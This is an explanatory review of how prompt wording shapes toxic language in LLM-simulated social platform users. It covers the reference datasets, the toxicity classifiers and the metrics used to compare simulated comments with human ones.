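# Prompts that allow, forbid or calibrate toxic language in role-playing language models

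## Why simulated users are too polite, and what an instruction can change

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of almost anyone a prompt describes. Researchers who study social platforms use this ability to create simulated users, each of which is a language model prompted to write as one particular user of a platform. Dozens or thousands of them, posting and replying to each other, make up a small artificial platform on which a researcher can change a rule and observe the effects. Researchers can rarely do this on real platforms, because the platforms restrict access to their data and nobody can rerun last month's arguments under a different moderation policy. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) describes a simulator called COSMOS that comes close to such a rerun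 by running each conversation twice, once with moderation and once without, and keeping everything else equal.

Simulated users tend to be more polite than the people they represent, which is a well-known weakness of the method. A single line in the prompt about swearing and insults can change how they write, sometimes more than the researcher wanted.

### How a model plays a user

A simulated user starts as a piece of text, the prompt. It usually contains a profile (a description of the person), something to write about, and an instruction. For a new post, the material is a topic; for a reply, it is the thread so far. The model then generates a text, and the simulator publishes that text under the user's name. An invented prompt of this kind might read:

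> **Profile:** 44 years old, electrician, politically independent, low agreeableness, high neuroticism.
>
> **Thread:** "The council has closed Mill Road to cars again this weekend."
>
> **Instruction:** Write a comment on this thread as the person described above, in no more than 100 words.

Agreeableness and neuroticism belong to the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. People low in agreeableness tend to be less cooperative and less sympathetic, and people high in neuroticism are more prone to anger and anxiety. A chatbot might answer this prompt with "I understand the reasons for the closure, but I hope the council will consider the effect on local tradespeople." Some electricians would write that, but others would write "Again? Which moron signs off on this?" It becomes a problem when the model writes polite comments for nearly everybody.

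Published simulators differ mostly in how much information they put into the profile. COSMOS lists age, income, education, politics and similar attributes from a large American survey, and adds Big Five scores from PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments. When a COSMOS user replies to a comment, the model receives that comment and the post at the top of the thread, but not the rest of the conversation. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) models 1,186 real X accounts and tries two profiles for each. The thin profile contains only a number for political leaning, from −1 (left) to 1 (right), while the rich one contains the person's username, biography and 30 of their tweets.

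### Where the politeness comes from

Developers first train a language model only to predict text. The result, called a base model, will continue whatever text it is given, whether a sermon or a flame war. Developers then train it to follow instructions, be helpful and avoid harmful output, which turns it into an assistant model. Nearly every chatbot the public uses is an assistant model.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the effect of this training inside three such models. They recorded the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it writes) while the models played up to 275 characters, and compared them with the activations behind the models' ordinary voice. The ordinary voice was at one extreme of the main dimension along which the characters varied. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the traits nearest to it included "patient", "diplomatic"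 and "supportive". The most distant included "petty", "sarcastic" and "irreverent", which are common traits in comment sections. The study did not count insults, so it gives a reason to expect simulated users to be polite but does not show how polite they are.

Comparisons of what simulated and real users write come mainly from customer service, where developers use simulated customers to test AI agents. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 1.0% of the messages that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of those humans wrote. The simulated customers were also uniformly polite and less accusatory than the humans. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that models used more hedging, politeness markers and face-saving phrases, while real users were blunter and more emotional, especially about failed deliveries.

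Evidence from social platforms counts for more here, because someone complaining about a parcel is in a different position from someone arguing about an election. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models write replies to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained a program to tell these replies from human ones using features such as length, emojis and toxicity. Toxicity ranked among the most useful features for nearly all the models. This shows that human and model replies differ in toxicity, but not which are more toxic. In Nudo and colleagues' data, the human replies were more toxic. A standard classifier marked about 5% of them as toxic, and only a small fraction of the replies that models wrote from the thin profile.

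The best evidence in these studies on whether assistant training makes simulated users too polite comes from Pagan and colleagues, who compared base and assistant versions of the same models. Replies from the base versions were harder to tell from human ones, but the test covered every difference in style at once, so it does not isolate toxicity.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, blame safety training for a related failure. They asked leading chatbots to play 800 fictional characters and scored each performance by starting from 5 and deducting points for lapses from character. The average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. All the models were chatbots, so the study had no comparison group without safety training. Most of the drop was between flawed but good characters and merely selfish ones. The models also often replaced scheming with plain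 aggression, so making a simulated user more aggressive does not necessarily make it more realistic.

Politeness also shows up as agreement. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025) simulated Reddit during the 2016 American election. GPT's comments mostly supported the candidate the forum favored or stayed neutral, and hardly ever opposed that candidate. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) say they chose an uncensored model, one tuned to seldom refuse requests, because of this pull toward courtesy and consensus.

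The politeness would be a minor flaw in many studies, but it can ruin a study of moderation. COSMOS sends a user a moderation message only after a comment that its classifier scores above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also fixes the random seed, so identical inputs yield identical text. If no comment exceeds the threshold, no message goes out, the moderated and unmoderated conversations are identical, and the experiment can't measure the effect of moderation. Research on how quarrels spread also needs simulated users who will start them.

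### Toxicity, scores and distributions

Toxicity here means rude, disrespectful or abusive language, as scored by a named classifier. Most of this work uses Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw will shut it down on December 31, 2026, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service also rates insults, profanity, threats and identity attacks separately.

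A toxicity score is the number from 0 to 1 that a classifier gives to one text. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a score from the Perspective classifier does not correspond to how severe a comment is, how common such comments are, or how many human raters would object to it, so a comment at 0.8 is not twice as bad as one at 0.4. Perspective also scores each text without its conversation, so the same words get the same score whether they are said to a friend or a stranger. In practice, researchers call every text above a chosen threshold toxic. COSMOS and Nudo and colleagues both use 0.6.

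The toxicity distribution is the spread of scores over a whole set of posts or comments. It can reveal what an average hides, as in these two invented sets of ten comments:

| Set | Scores | Average | Share above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten comments at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |
| B | eight comments at 0.05, two at 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% |

Sets A and B have the same average toxicity, but everyone in A is slightly brusque, while in B most people are civil and two comments are abusive. A moderator using a threshold of 0.6 would step in twice in B and never in A.

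Even if a simulation matches the real distribution of toxicity, the wrong users may be writing the abusive comments, or writing them in response to the wrong things. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compared simulated shoppers with real purchase records, argues that the simulators failed specifically on people whose real willingness to buy was declining, rather than being too nice across the board. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) distinguishes the overall level of a behavior from how much it depends on what the other party has just written. When an assistant challenged the user's stated opinion, one GPT simulator changed its pushback far less than real users did, while a second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer. Both studies concern customers and chatbot users rather than platform users, but simulations of platform users could fail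 in the same ways.

### Capability, default and instruction

When a simulated user turns out polite or abusive, it is easy to confuse the model's capability, its default and the instruction in the prompt. Capability is what the model can write under at least one prompt, the default is what it writes when the prompt doesn't specify how polite the user should be, and the instruction is what the model is told to write.

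A model that is polite by default may still be able to write toxic language, and assuming otherwise is the most common mistake. In an experiment by Nudo and colleagues, neither prompt mentioned insults or swearing, and both ended with the same request for a short reply in keeping with the profile. The models wrote few toxic replies when given the thin profile. Toxicity rose when the prompt included 30 of the person's own tweets, and Google's models exceeded the human level. The models could already write toxic replies, and changing the profile was enough to elicit them.

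Models in public use show a similar pattern. *@GrokSet* (2026) examined replies by Grok, the AI assistant that answers people on X, and found that it was rarely toxic unprompted. Its toxic replies clustered in conversations where a user had told it to adopt a persona, or where a user was already being abusive and Grok matched the tone. On Chirper.ai, a platform where every account is a language model, 31% of accounts had shared at least one toxic post, according to *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026). Models in such settings are therefore not always polite, but the figure doesn't show how common toxic posts were, because an account that posts often has many chances to be counted.

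A model that refuses nothing may still write more mildly than an ordinary person would. It can agree to play the angry electrician and still produce a measured paragraph about traffic planning. Fidone and colleagues used an uncensored model for COSMOS and found it still "biased towards safe language" until the prompt explicitly mentioned toxic language.

### Five ways to word the instruction

A prompt can handle toxic language in at least five ways. The sentences below are invented.

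| Instruction | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | "Write a comment on this thread as the person described above." | Everything; the default decides |
| Permissive | "You may swear or insult people if you want to." | When, and for whom, insults are in character |
| Calibrated | "Judge from this person's character and from the thread whether to swear or insult anyone." | The judgment itself, now tied to the profile and the context |
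| Forbidding | "Do not swear or insult anyone." | Other ways of being hostile, such as sarcasm |
| Demanding | "Include at least one insult in your comment." | Only the target and the wording |

COSMOS compared the silent, permissive and calibrated kinds, and the calibrated instruction came closest to human comments.

Prompts in real use are often less tidy than this. In *Y Social*, Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2024) present a simulated platform they built for other researchers to use. Every request to the model opens with an order not to produce "unacceptable content". When a simulated user is to write a comment, the prompt adds "Avoid excessive politeness" and allows the reply to be controversial and provocative. These instructions conflict, and nobody can tell from the wording alone which the model will follow.

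Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter a good deal. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested an instruction that limited a simulated customer's use of "please", "thank you", "sorry" and the like to one or two instances per conversation. In a rerun of 18 tasks, with GPT-4o playing both the customer and the agent under test, the agent's success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%, but 11 tasks moved into a different difficulty category. The instruction also made the simulated customer more like some groups of human speakers, including Indian and Kenyan participants, and less like others, including Nigerians.

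### Matching a stated population

What an instruction should achieve depends on its purpose. Someone testing a chatbot's safeguards may want the most toxic output they can get, while a company deploying the same chatbot wants as little as possible. A researcher simulating a platform wants the toxicity distribution of the simulated comments to resemble that of real comments by a specific group of people in a specific place. For COSMOS, Fidone and colleagues say the prompt should neither promote nor inhibit toxic language, and they use the distribution in PANDORA's Reddit comments as the standard.

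By this standard, an instruction can make simulated users either too polite or too toxic. If 5% of the human comments score above 0.6, a simulation with none or with 25% is wrong. Any claim that a simulation is realistic must also specify the population it represents. Nudo and colleagues measured the 5% in comments from politically active accounts on X during the 2024 American presidential election. A gardening forum would presumably have a lower figure, so an instruction that faithfully reproduced the election accounts would make simulated gardeners too rude.

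## Choosing the human comments and the toxicity classifier

To judge whether an instruction makes simulated users too polite or too toxic, a researcher needs human comments for comparison and a classifier to score both the human and simulated comments. Either choice can change the result. For example, a classifier that relies mainly on swear words will miss simulated users who are nasty without swearing.

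### What should match

The human comments should come from the platform and period that the simulation represents. They should also match the simulated comments in topic, type of text (opening posts or replies) and approximate length.

Toxicity scores can differ greatly between types of text. Tomašević and colleagues simulated the technology forum of Voat, a defunct site modeled on Reddit, and scored 30 one-month samples of the real forum for comparison. The real opening posts had an average toxicity score of 0.03, while the comments averaged about 0.19. A simulation could match both averages and still miss the overall average because it produced too large a share of opening posts.

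Differences in topic can distort the comparison in the same way. Fidone and colleagues gave COSMOS users topics that were half potentially contentious, such as abortion and gun control, and half neutral, such as food and cinema. Their human comments come from whichever Reddit forums they happened to use. If the human and COSMOS comments differ in toxicity, the mix of topics could be part of the reason.

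Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 85 words of English. Hartmann and colleagues note that its published documentation doesn't mention this limit. COSMOS users may write up to 100 words, so an insult at the end of a long comment could go unscored. The simplest remedy is to cut the human and model texts to the same length.

Nudo and colleagues came closest to fully matching the human and model comments. Each model replied to the same post on X that a real user had answered, so the replies shared a platform, topic and type of text. They were not matched for length, because the prompt limited the models to 100 characters and the users had no such instruction.

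Researchers should also use separate comments for tuning and testing. Tomašević and colleagues used 10 samples from Voat to set their simulation's activity levels and 30 others to test it. Fidone and colleagues used the same Reddit collection to supply personality scores, choose the model and prompt, and check the realism of the result. Their simulation therefore resembles that collection partly because they used the collection to choose the model and prompt.

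### Three references in use

| Reference | Human texts | Period | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDORA | 17.6 million Reddit comments | From 2015 | No opening posts or complete threads |
| MADOC | 236 million comments and 18.9 million posts from Reddit, Voat, Bluesky and Koo | 2012–2024 | No replies to replies |
| X election posts | 22 million posts | May–July 2024 | Only posts matching election keywords |

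PANDORA, the collection behind COSMOS, began with Reddit users who had posted their personality test results. Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) report in *PANDORA Talks* that only 1,608 of its 10,288 users have scores for the Big Five traits. On average, these users were less agreeable, less conscientious and less extraverted than most people who take such tests. Those who gave their age were 25.7 years old on average. Gjurković and colleagues warn that their users may not be representative of Reddit and are certainly not representative of the general population. Fidone and colleagues found slightly more toxicity among the less agreeable PANDORA users, so the group with Big Five scores may be a little ruder than Reddit as a whole.

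Of the three references, only PANDORA can show how toxicity varies with personality. It is much less useful for studying how people respond to each other, because it groups comments by user and not by thread. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) therefore had to go back to Reddit and collect the full discussions under 600 posts. Anyone who needs opening posts can use PANDORA's predecessor, MBTI9k, which contains 354,996 of them according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025).

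Tomašević and colleagues took their Voat samples from *Multi-Platform Aggregated Dataset of Online Communities (MADOC)* (Mitrović Dankulov, Tomašević and colleagues, 2025), which matches 12 Reddit communities with Voat communities of the same name. Six of the Reddit communities cover general interests such as gaming and technology. The other six are controversial, and Reddit eventually banned four of them. Voat was open from 2014 to 2020, and many communities that Reddit had banned moved there, as *I Can't Keep It Up* (2022) describes.

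Voat's technology forum can therefore represent a small, permissive forum with right-leaning members, but not Reddit's technology forum, which has 1.3 million users in MADOC compared with 19,000 for Voat's. The choice of months also matters, because the forum may have had quite different members before and after a Reddit ban. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) points out that even a small fraction of displaced Reddit users could be a large influx for Voat. MADOC also keeps only direct replies to opening posts, which makes it a poor standard for long arguments.

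The X posts used by Nudo and colleagues come from a public collection that Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Public Dataset Tracking Social Media Discourse*. They searched X for terms such as "Biden", "MAGA" and "letsgobrandon", and left the study of suspected bots for later. Some of the "human" posts may thus be automated. (MADOC's compilers removed Reddit and Voat accounts if more than 70% of their texts contained the phrase "I am a bot", which catches only the honest bots.)

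Nudo and colleagues chose only users in this collection who had at least 50 earlier posts. These users were unusually active. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) counted 17.8 million election posts by 2.7 million users over the same three months, an average of fewer than seven each. Nudo and colleagues found 5% of replies toxic, but those replies came from some of the most active participants in an election argument, so the figure is weak evidence of how toxic ordinary X users are.

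### Comments that moderators had already deleted

Researchers usually collect human comments after moderators have reviewed them. Suppose people write 1,000 comments on a forum and 80 score above 0.6 for toxicity. If moderators delete 30 of those 80 before an archive copies the page, the archive holds 970 comments, 50 of them toxic. The researcher then measures a toxicity rate of 5.2% instead of 8%. The size of this error depends on how strict the moderators are and how soon the archive copies each comment. Moderation also changes what people write, since some hold back for fear of a ban and others leave.

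This problem particularly affects COSMOS, because Fidone and colleagues compare the toxicity of its unmoderated conversations with that of comments from Reddit, which has moderators. A prompt that matches PANDORA's toxicity perfectly may produce simulated users who are less toxic than people would be on a site without moderation. The simulated moderators would then have less toxicity to reduce than real ones do.

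Voat tolerated much more, but using its comments doesn't solve this problem. Many of its users had arrived after Reddit banned their communities, so any difference between the two technology forums mixes the effect of moderation with a difference in who was posting. Bans can also leave gaps in the data. Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate in 2015 for systematic harassment, and MADOC contains 1.4 million comments from the community but no opening posts. A researcher can therefore score those comments but can't give a simulated user the posts they answered.

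### Two classifiers trained for different things

Perspective API scored the comments for COSMOS and for Nudo and colleagues. Its official definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions allowed the people who labeled its training data to mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. The classifier therefore learned a broader idea of toxicity than the definition most papers quote.

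The 0.6 threshold in both studies is a convention from earlier research, but *Optimus* (2025) uses 0.5 for Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as an example from work on language models. Both *aiXamine* (2025) and *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) interpret a score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten people would find the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, which is unlike any real forum. It is safer to report the share of comments above several thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and check whether the conclusion holds at each.

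Tomašević and colleagues used a different classifier, ToxiGen-RoBERTa. Researchers often adapt the language model RoBERTa to sort texts into categories, and this version learned to recognize toxicity from a dataset called ToxiGen. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 write 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups. Half were hateful and half harmless, and 98.2% contained no profanity or slurs. The researchers wanted classifiers to recognize subtle hate and to stop mistaking harmless mentions of minorities for attacks. Extra training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers by 7% to 19% on three sets of human-written examples.

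ToxiGen-RoBERTa is thus best suited to detecting veiled contempt for a group of people. A comment like "Which moron signs off on this?" openly insults one person, and ToxiGen contains almost nothing like it. Tomašević and colleagues acknowledge that the training data differs from forum comments. They preferred a classifier they could run on their own computers because it would not change and others could repeat the analysis. Their choice makes sense, but it means that an average of 0.19 on Voat can't be compared with a score of 0.19 from Perspective.

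### Where classifiers go wrong

Toxicity classifiers can mistake friendly swearing, such as "Holy shit, you passed!", for toxicity. Detoxify is the most used open alternative to Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues quote its warning that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". An instruction that makes simulated users swear more may therefore raise their toxicity scores even if they don't attack each other more.

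Dialect causes similar false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Scores also vary by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. These errors can distort a comparison if real users write in dialect and simulated users write in standard English.

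Classifiers also miss hostility that contains no obvious trigger words. Some of the detectors that Hartvigsen and colleagues tested missed a sentence claiming that a group was bred to be good at sports and little else, while some flagged a harmless sentence that listed racism and sexism as wrong. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a language model used as a detector missed 24 of the 112 posts that human labelers had marked as toxic. Ten of the 24 used sarcasm or mild derision. Such misses could matter a lot for simulated users, because a model trained to be courteous may express contempt in courteous language, which a classifier would then rate as less toxic than a reader would.

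Classifiers may also make errors specific to machine-written text. Hartvigsen and colleagues used a search procedure to steer GPT-3 toward sentences that a detector would misjudge, and the sentences fooled other detectors too. Simulated users aren't steered this way, so their comments should be easier to score. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) scored text from Google's small model Gemma 2 with both Detoxify and Perspective and found a correlation of 0.91. But Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so the two classifiers may well make the same mistakes. None of these studies measured whether a classifier makes more errors on simulated comments than on human ones, which matters most to a researcher comparing the two.

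Classifiers with different origins can disagree sharply. *ShareChat* (2025) reports substantially different toxicity rates from Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service for the same chatbot conversations, although its very low threshold of 0.1 for Detoxify may explain some of the difference. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compared several classifiers with human labels on Reddit posts about otome games, a genre of romance games aimed mainly at women:

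| Classifier | Share of toxic texts it found | Share of its flags that were correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 39% | 25% | 93% |
| OpenAI moderation | 6% | 17% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model used as a detector | 57% | 74% | 98% |

Three out of four texts that Perspective flagged were not toxic according to the human labels. This isn't visible in the accuracy figures, because nearly all the texts were harmless and even a classifier that never flagged anything would score high. The ranking was also different in *Optimus*, which used other data and an older OpenAI model, and found that OpenAI's service did slightly better than Perspective. Researchers therefore can't assume that a classifier that did well on someone else's comments will do well on theirs.

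### What replaces Perspective API

Perspective API is due to close at the end of December, so new projects can no longer rely on it. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and larger quotas in February, and will not help users move to another service. Existing scores will remain usable, but after the closure researchers will not be able to score new simulated comments with Perspective and compare them with the human comments already scored. Anyone extending the COSMOS comparison will have to score PANDORA again with another classifier.

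No tool is a straightforward successor to Perspective. Detoxify is free and runs on a researcher's own computer, but it covers seven languages to Perspective's 18 and uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models with downloadable weights, let researchers define harmful content in the prompt. This is flexible, but teams that use different prompts measure different things. Some recent studies, including the otome and anti-AI studies, asked a general language model to label each comment.

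Hartmann and colleagues recommend using models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, and human labels where possible. They also ask researchers who use a language model as the judge to publish its settings and prompt. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a record of the tool, but advise using them only for comparison with past results.

### Scoring both sides fairly

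The same version of the same classifier should score both the human and the simulated comments, ideally on the same day if it is an online service. Jigsaw retrained its Perspective classifier without announcing every change. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test set for language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although the texts were identical. A researcher who scored human comments before the change and simulated ones after it could have wrongly concluded that the simulation was too polite.

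Using the same version doesn't help if the classifier makes different errors on the two sides. Let *p* be the true share of toxic comments, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless comments that it flags by mistake. The share it flags in total is then

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

In a hypothetical example, 5% of the human comments and 5% of the simulated ones are toxic, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless comments in each set. It catches 80% of the toxic human comments, which are full of swear words, but only 40% of the toxic simulated ones, which rely on sarcasm. It therefore flags about 5% of the human comments and 3% of the simulated ones, which makes the simulation look too polite even though the true rates are equal.

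The researcher can estimate *s* and *f* by hand-checking a sample from each side, then recover the true share as *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The labelers should see the thread but not know whether a person or a model wrote the comment. If 5% of comments are toxic, a purely random sample of 200 would contain only about ten toxic ones, so it is more efficient to draw some comments from each range of scores, including the lowest, and weight the results by how common each range is. *Anti-AI in the Wild* shows why these checks matter. Its detector flagged 3.1% of posts in general AI communities, while human labelers marked only 1.8%, and correcting for this widened the gap between those communities and the polarized ones.

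Researchers should report profanity, insults and identity attacks separately when the classifier allows it. A simulation can match the human share of comments scoring above 0.6 even if its users mostly swear without targeting anyone, while the real users insulted each other. Perspective and Detoxify both provide separate scores, although Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw defined each category in only one sentence and never explained how the categories relate to overall toxicity. In Tomašević and colleagues' study, ToxiGen-RoBERTa gave each text a single toxicity score, so identifying the kind of hostility it had detected required reading the comments.

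## Measuring how far simulated toxicity is from human toxicity

Once the same classifier has scored the human and the simulated comments, the researcher has two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The researcher can reduce the difference between the lists to a single number in several ways, and the choice of method can change which prompt comes closest to the human comments.

In this invented example, one model has written comments under three instructions, and the researcher has sorted all the scores into four ranges, or bins:

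| Toxicity score | Human | Silent | Permissive | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 70% | 93% | 40% | 68% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 15% | 5% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 8% | 1.5% | 15% | 9% |
| 0.6–1 | 7% | 0.5% | 27% | 8% |

The silent instruction makes the simulated users too polite, the permissive one makes them too toxic, and the calibrated one makes their comments nearly as toxic as the human ones. The calibrated instruction does best on every measure below, but which of the other two does worst depends on the measure.

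### Averages, shares and quantiles

If each comment's score is the midpoint of its bin, the mean score is about 0.21 for the humans, 0.12 for the silent instruction, 0.39 for the permissive one and 0.22 for the calibrated one.

Most comments score near zero for toxicity, so the mean depends heavily on a few abusive ones. In Tomašević and colleagues' simulations of Voat's technology forum, the mean score was 0.143, but the median was 0.009. The 12.6% of texts that scored above 0.5 accounted for more than half of the total score.

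The share above a threshold *t* is easier to interpret:

share above *t* = (number of comments scoring above *t*) / (number of comments)

With a threshold of 0.6, the shares in the example are 7% for the humans and 0.5%, 27% and 8% for the three instructions. The share is the most useful figure for a study of moderation, because it determines how often the simulated moderator steps in. However, it treats a score of 0.61 the same as 0.99 but differently from 0.59.

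Quantiles describe the distribution at several points. The 90th percentile, for example, is the score that 90% of comments do not exceed. In the example it lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for the human comments and the calibrated instruction, below 0.2 for the silent instruction and above 0.6 for the permissive one. The median is much less informative here, since it is below 0.2 for everything except the permissive instruction. Subtracting the human quantile from the simulated one gives the gap at that point:

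Δ*q* = simulated quantile at *q* − human quantile at *q*

Fidone and colleagues used this difference to compare moderated with unmoderated conversations in COSMOS, and found that moderation mainly affected the most toxic fifth of the distribution. They also reported the relative change in total toxicity, the sum of all the scores. Totals are suitable for comparing two versions of one conversation, although banning a user lowers the total simply by removing comments. Human and simulated collections usually differ in size, so it is better to compare their means.

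All these figures show whether the simulation is too polite or too toxic. The distances that follow compare the whole simulated and human distributions but don't show the direction of the error.

### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the shares bin by bin. If *pᵢ* is the human share in bin *i* and *qᵢ* the simulated share, then

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

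The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the silent instruction, the four bins contribute −0.199, 0.165, 0.134 and 0.185, which add up to 0.285. The top bin contributes a lot even though it holds only 7% of the human comments, because comments in that bin are 14 times as common among humans as in the simulation.

Swapping *P* and *Q* changes the result:

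| Distance from the human comments | Silent | Permissive | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(human ‖ simulated) | 0.285 | 0.220 | 0.0015 |
| KL(simulated ‖ human) | 0.171 | 0.268 | 0.0016 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0004 |
| Earth mover's distance, in bins | 0.425 | 0.77 | 0.05 |

The silent instruction looks worse in the first row and the permissive one looks worse in the second, although the comments are the same in both. KL(human ‖ simulated) is large when the model rarely writes something that people do write, such as abuse under the silent instruction. KL(simulated ‖ human) is large when the model often writes something that people rarely write. A researcher worried about missing abuse would want KL(human ‖ simulated), and one worried about excessive abuse would want KL(simulated ‖ human). A KL value means little unless the researcher also reports the order of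 the two distributions.

Fidone and colleagues used KL divergence to help choose the COSMOS prompt, and the prompt they chose scored 0.07. They describe converting the toxicity scores into probability distributions but don't specify the order of the distributions, the bins or any smoothing, so readers can't recalculate the figure from the paper alone.

### Two distances that don't depend on the order

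Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem of order by comparing both distributions with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

With natural logarithms, Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.693 for distributions that don't overlap. The divergence from human toxicity is nearly the same for instructions that don't mention toxic language (0.050) and instructions that allow it (0.058).

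KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence don't account for the order of the bins, so shuffling the rows of the table wouldn't change the result. A model that makes mild comments slightly rude can therefore get the same distance as one that makes them vicious.

Earth mover's distance, which many papers call Wasserstein distance, does use the order. Imagine each distribution as a row of heaps of earth. The distance is the least work that turns one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. For scores along a single line, the calculation needs only the cumulative shares, *F*(*k*), which give the fraction of comments in bin *k* or below:

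EMD(*P*, *Q*) = Σ |*F*ₚ(*k*) − *F*_q(*k*)|

Under the permissive instruction, the cumulative shares differ from the human ones by 0.30, 0.27 and 0.20 after the first three bins, which add up to a distance of 0.77. Simulated comments would therefore have to move about three quarters of a bin on average to match the human distribution. The distance under the silent instruction is 0.425, so by this measure its comments are much closer to human toxicity.

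These figures count every step between neighboring bins as equal, although the top bin is twice as wide as the others. Researchers can avoid this by applying the same formula to the raw scores. For the two invented sets of ten comments in the first section, which both had a mean of 0.20, the distance is 0.24, because eight comments move by 0.15 and two by 0.60. But if one set is more toxic than the other at every quantile, the distance equals the difference between the means.

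Earth mover's distance is also a weak fit for toxicity because it treats a change in score from 0.1 to 0.3 as equal to one from 0.7 to 0.9. Classifier scores don't measure severity, so the second change may matter far more to readers. For most simulations, the clearest report would combine the share of scores above a few thresholds with the earth mover's distance on raw scores, and would include KL divergence only alongside the order of the two distributions and the bins used.

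### Bins, empty bins and smoothing

The choice of bins alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose the researcher in the example merges the lowest three bins, leaving one bin for scores below 0.6 and one for scores above it. KL(human ‖ simulated) is then 0.122 for the silent instruction and 0.131 for the permissive one, so the permissive instruction looks slightly worse, whereas the silent one looked worse with four bins. Merging bins can lower KL divergence but never raise it, because it discards differences between the merged bins. Values from studies that use different bins therefore aren't comparable.

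If the bins are very narrow, some will be empty by chance. When people wrote comments in a bin where the model wrote none, *qᵢ* is zero and KL(human ‖ simulated) is infinite. This is a real risk with polite models. For example, the silent instruction's shares could come from 200 comments, with 186, 10, 3 and 1 in the four bins. If the single toxic comment had scored 0.58 instead of 0.62, the divergence would have been infinite instead of 0.285.

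The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number *a* to the count in every bin. With *nᵢ* comments in bin *i*, *n* comments in all and *k* bins,

*qᵢ* = (*nᵢ* + *a*) / (*n* + *ka*)

The KL divergence then depends on *a*, the amount added to each bin. For counts of 186, 10, 4 and 0, adding 1 gives a divergence of 0.245, while adding 0.01 gives 0.584. Researchers should choose the bins and the smoothing before they see the results, and check whether other reasonable choices give the same ranking. Jensen–Shannon and earth mover's distances stay finite when a bin is empty, so they don't need smoothing.

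### How many comments are enough

The model's outputs are a sample, and another batch from the same prompt would contain a different number of toxic comments. If the true toxic share is *p* and the researcher collects *n* independent outputs, the observed share will fall within roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

of the true one in 95% of batches. For a true share of 8% and 100 outputs, this is about 5 percentage points either way. One batch could easily contain 4% toxic comments and the next 12%, without any change in the prompt. With 1,000 outputs the margin shrinks to 1.7 points, and a margin of 1 point takes about 2,800.

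The human share is also estimated from a sample. If both samples contain 100 comments and both true shares are 8%, the observed shares can differ by up to 7.5 points by chance. The formula becomes inaccurate when toxic comments are very rare. If a prompt produces none in 100 outputs, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true toxic share could still be as high as 3%.

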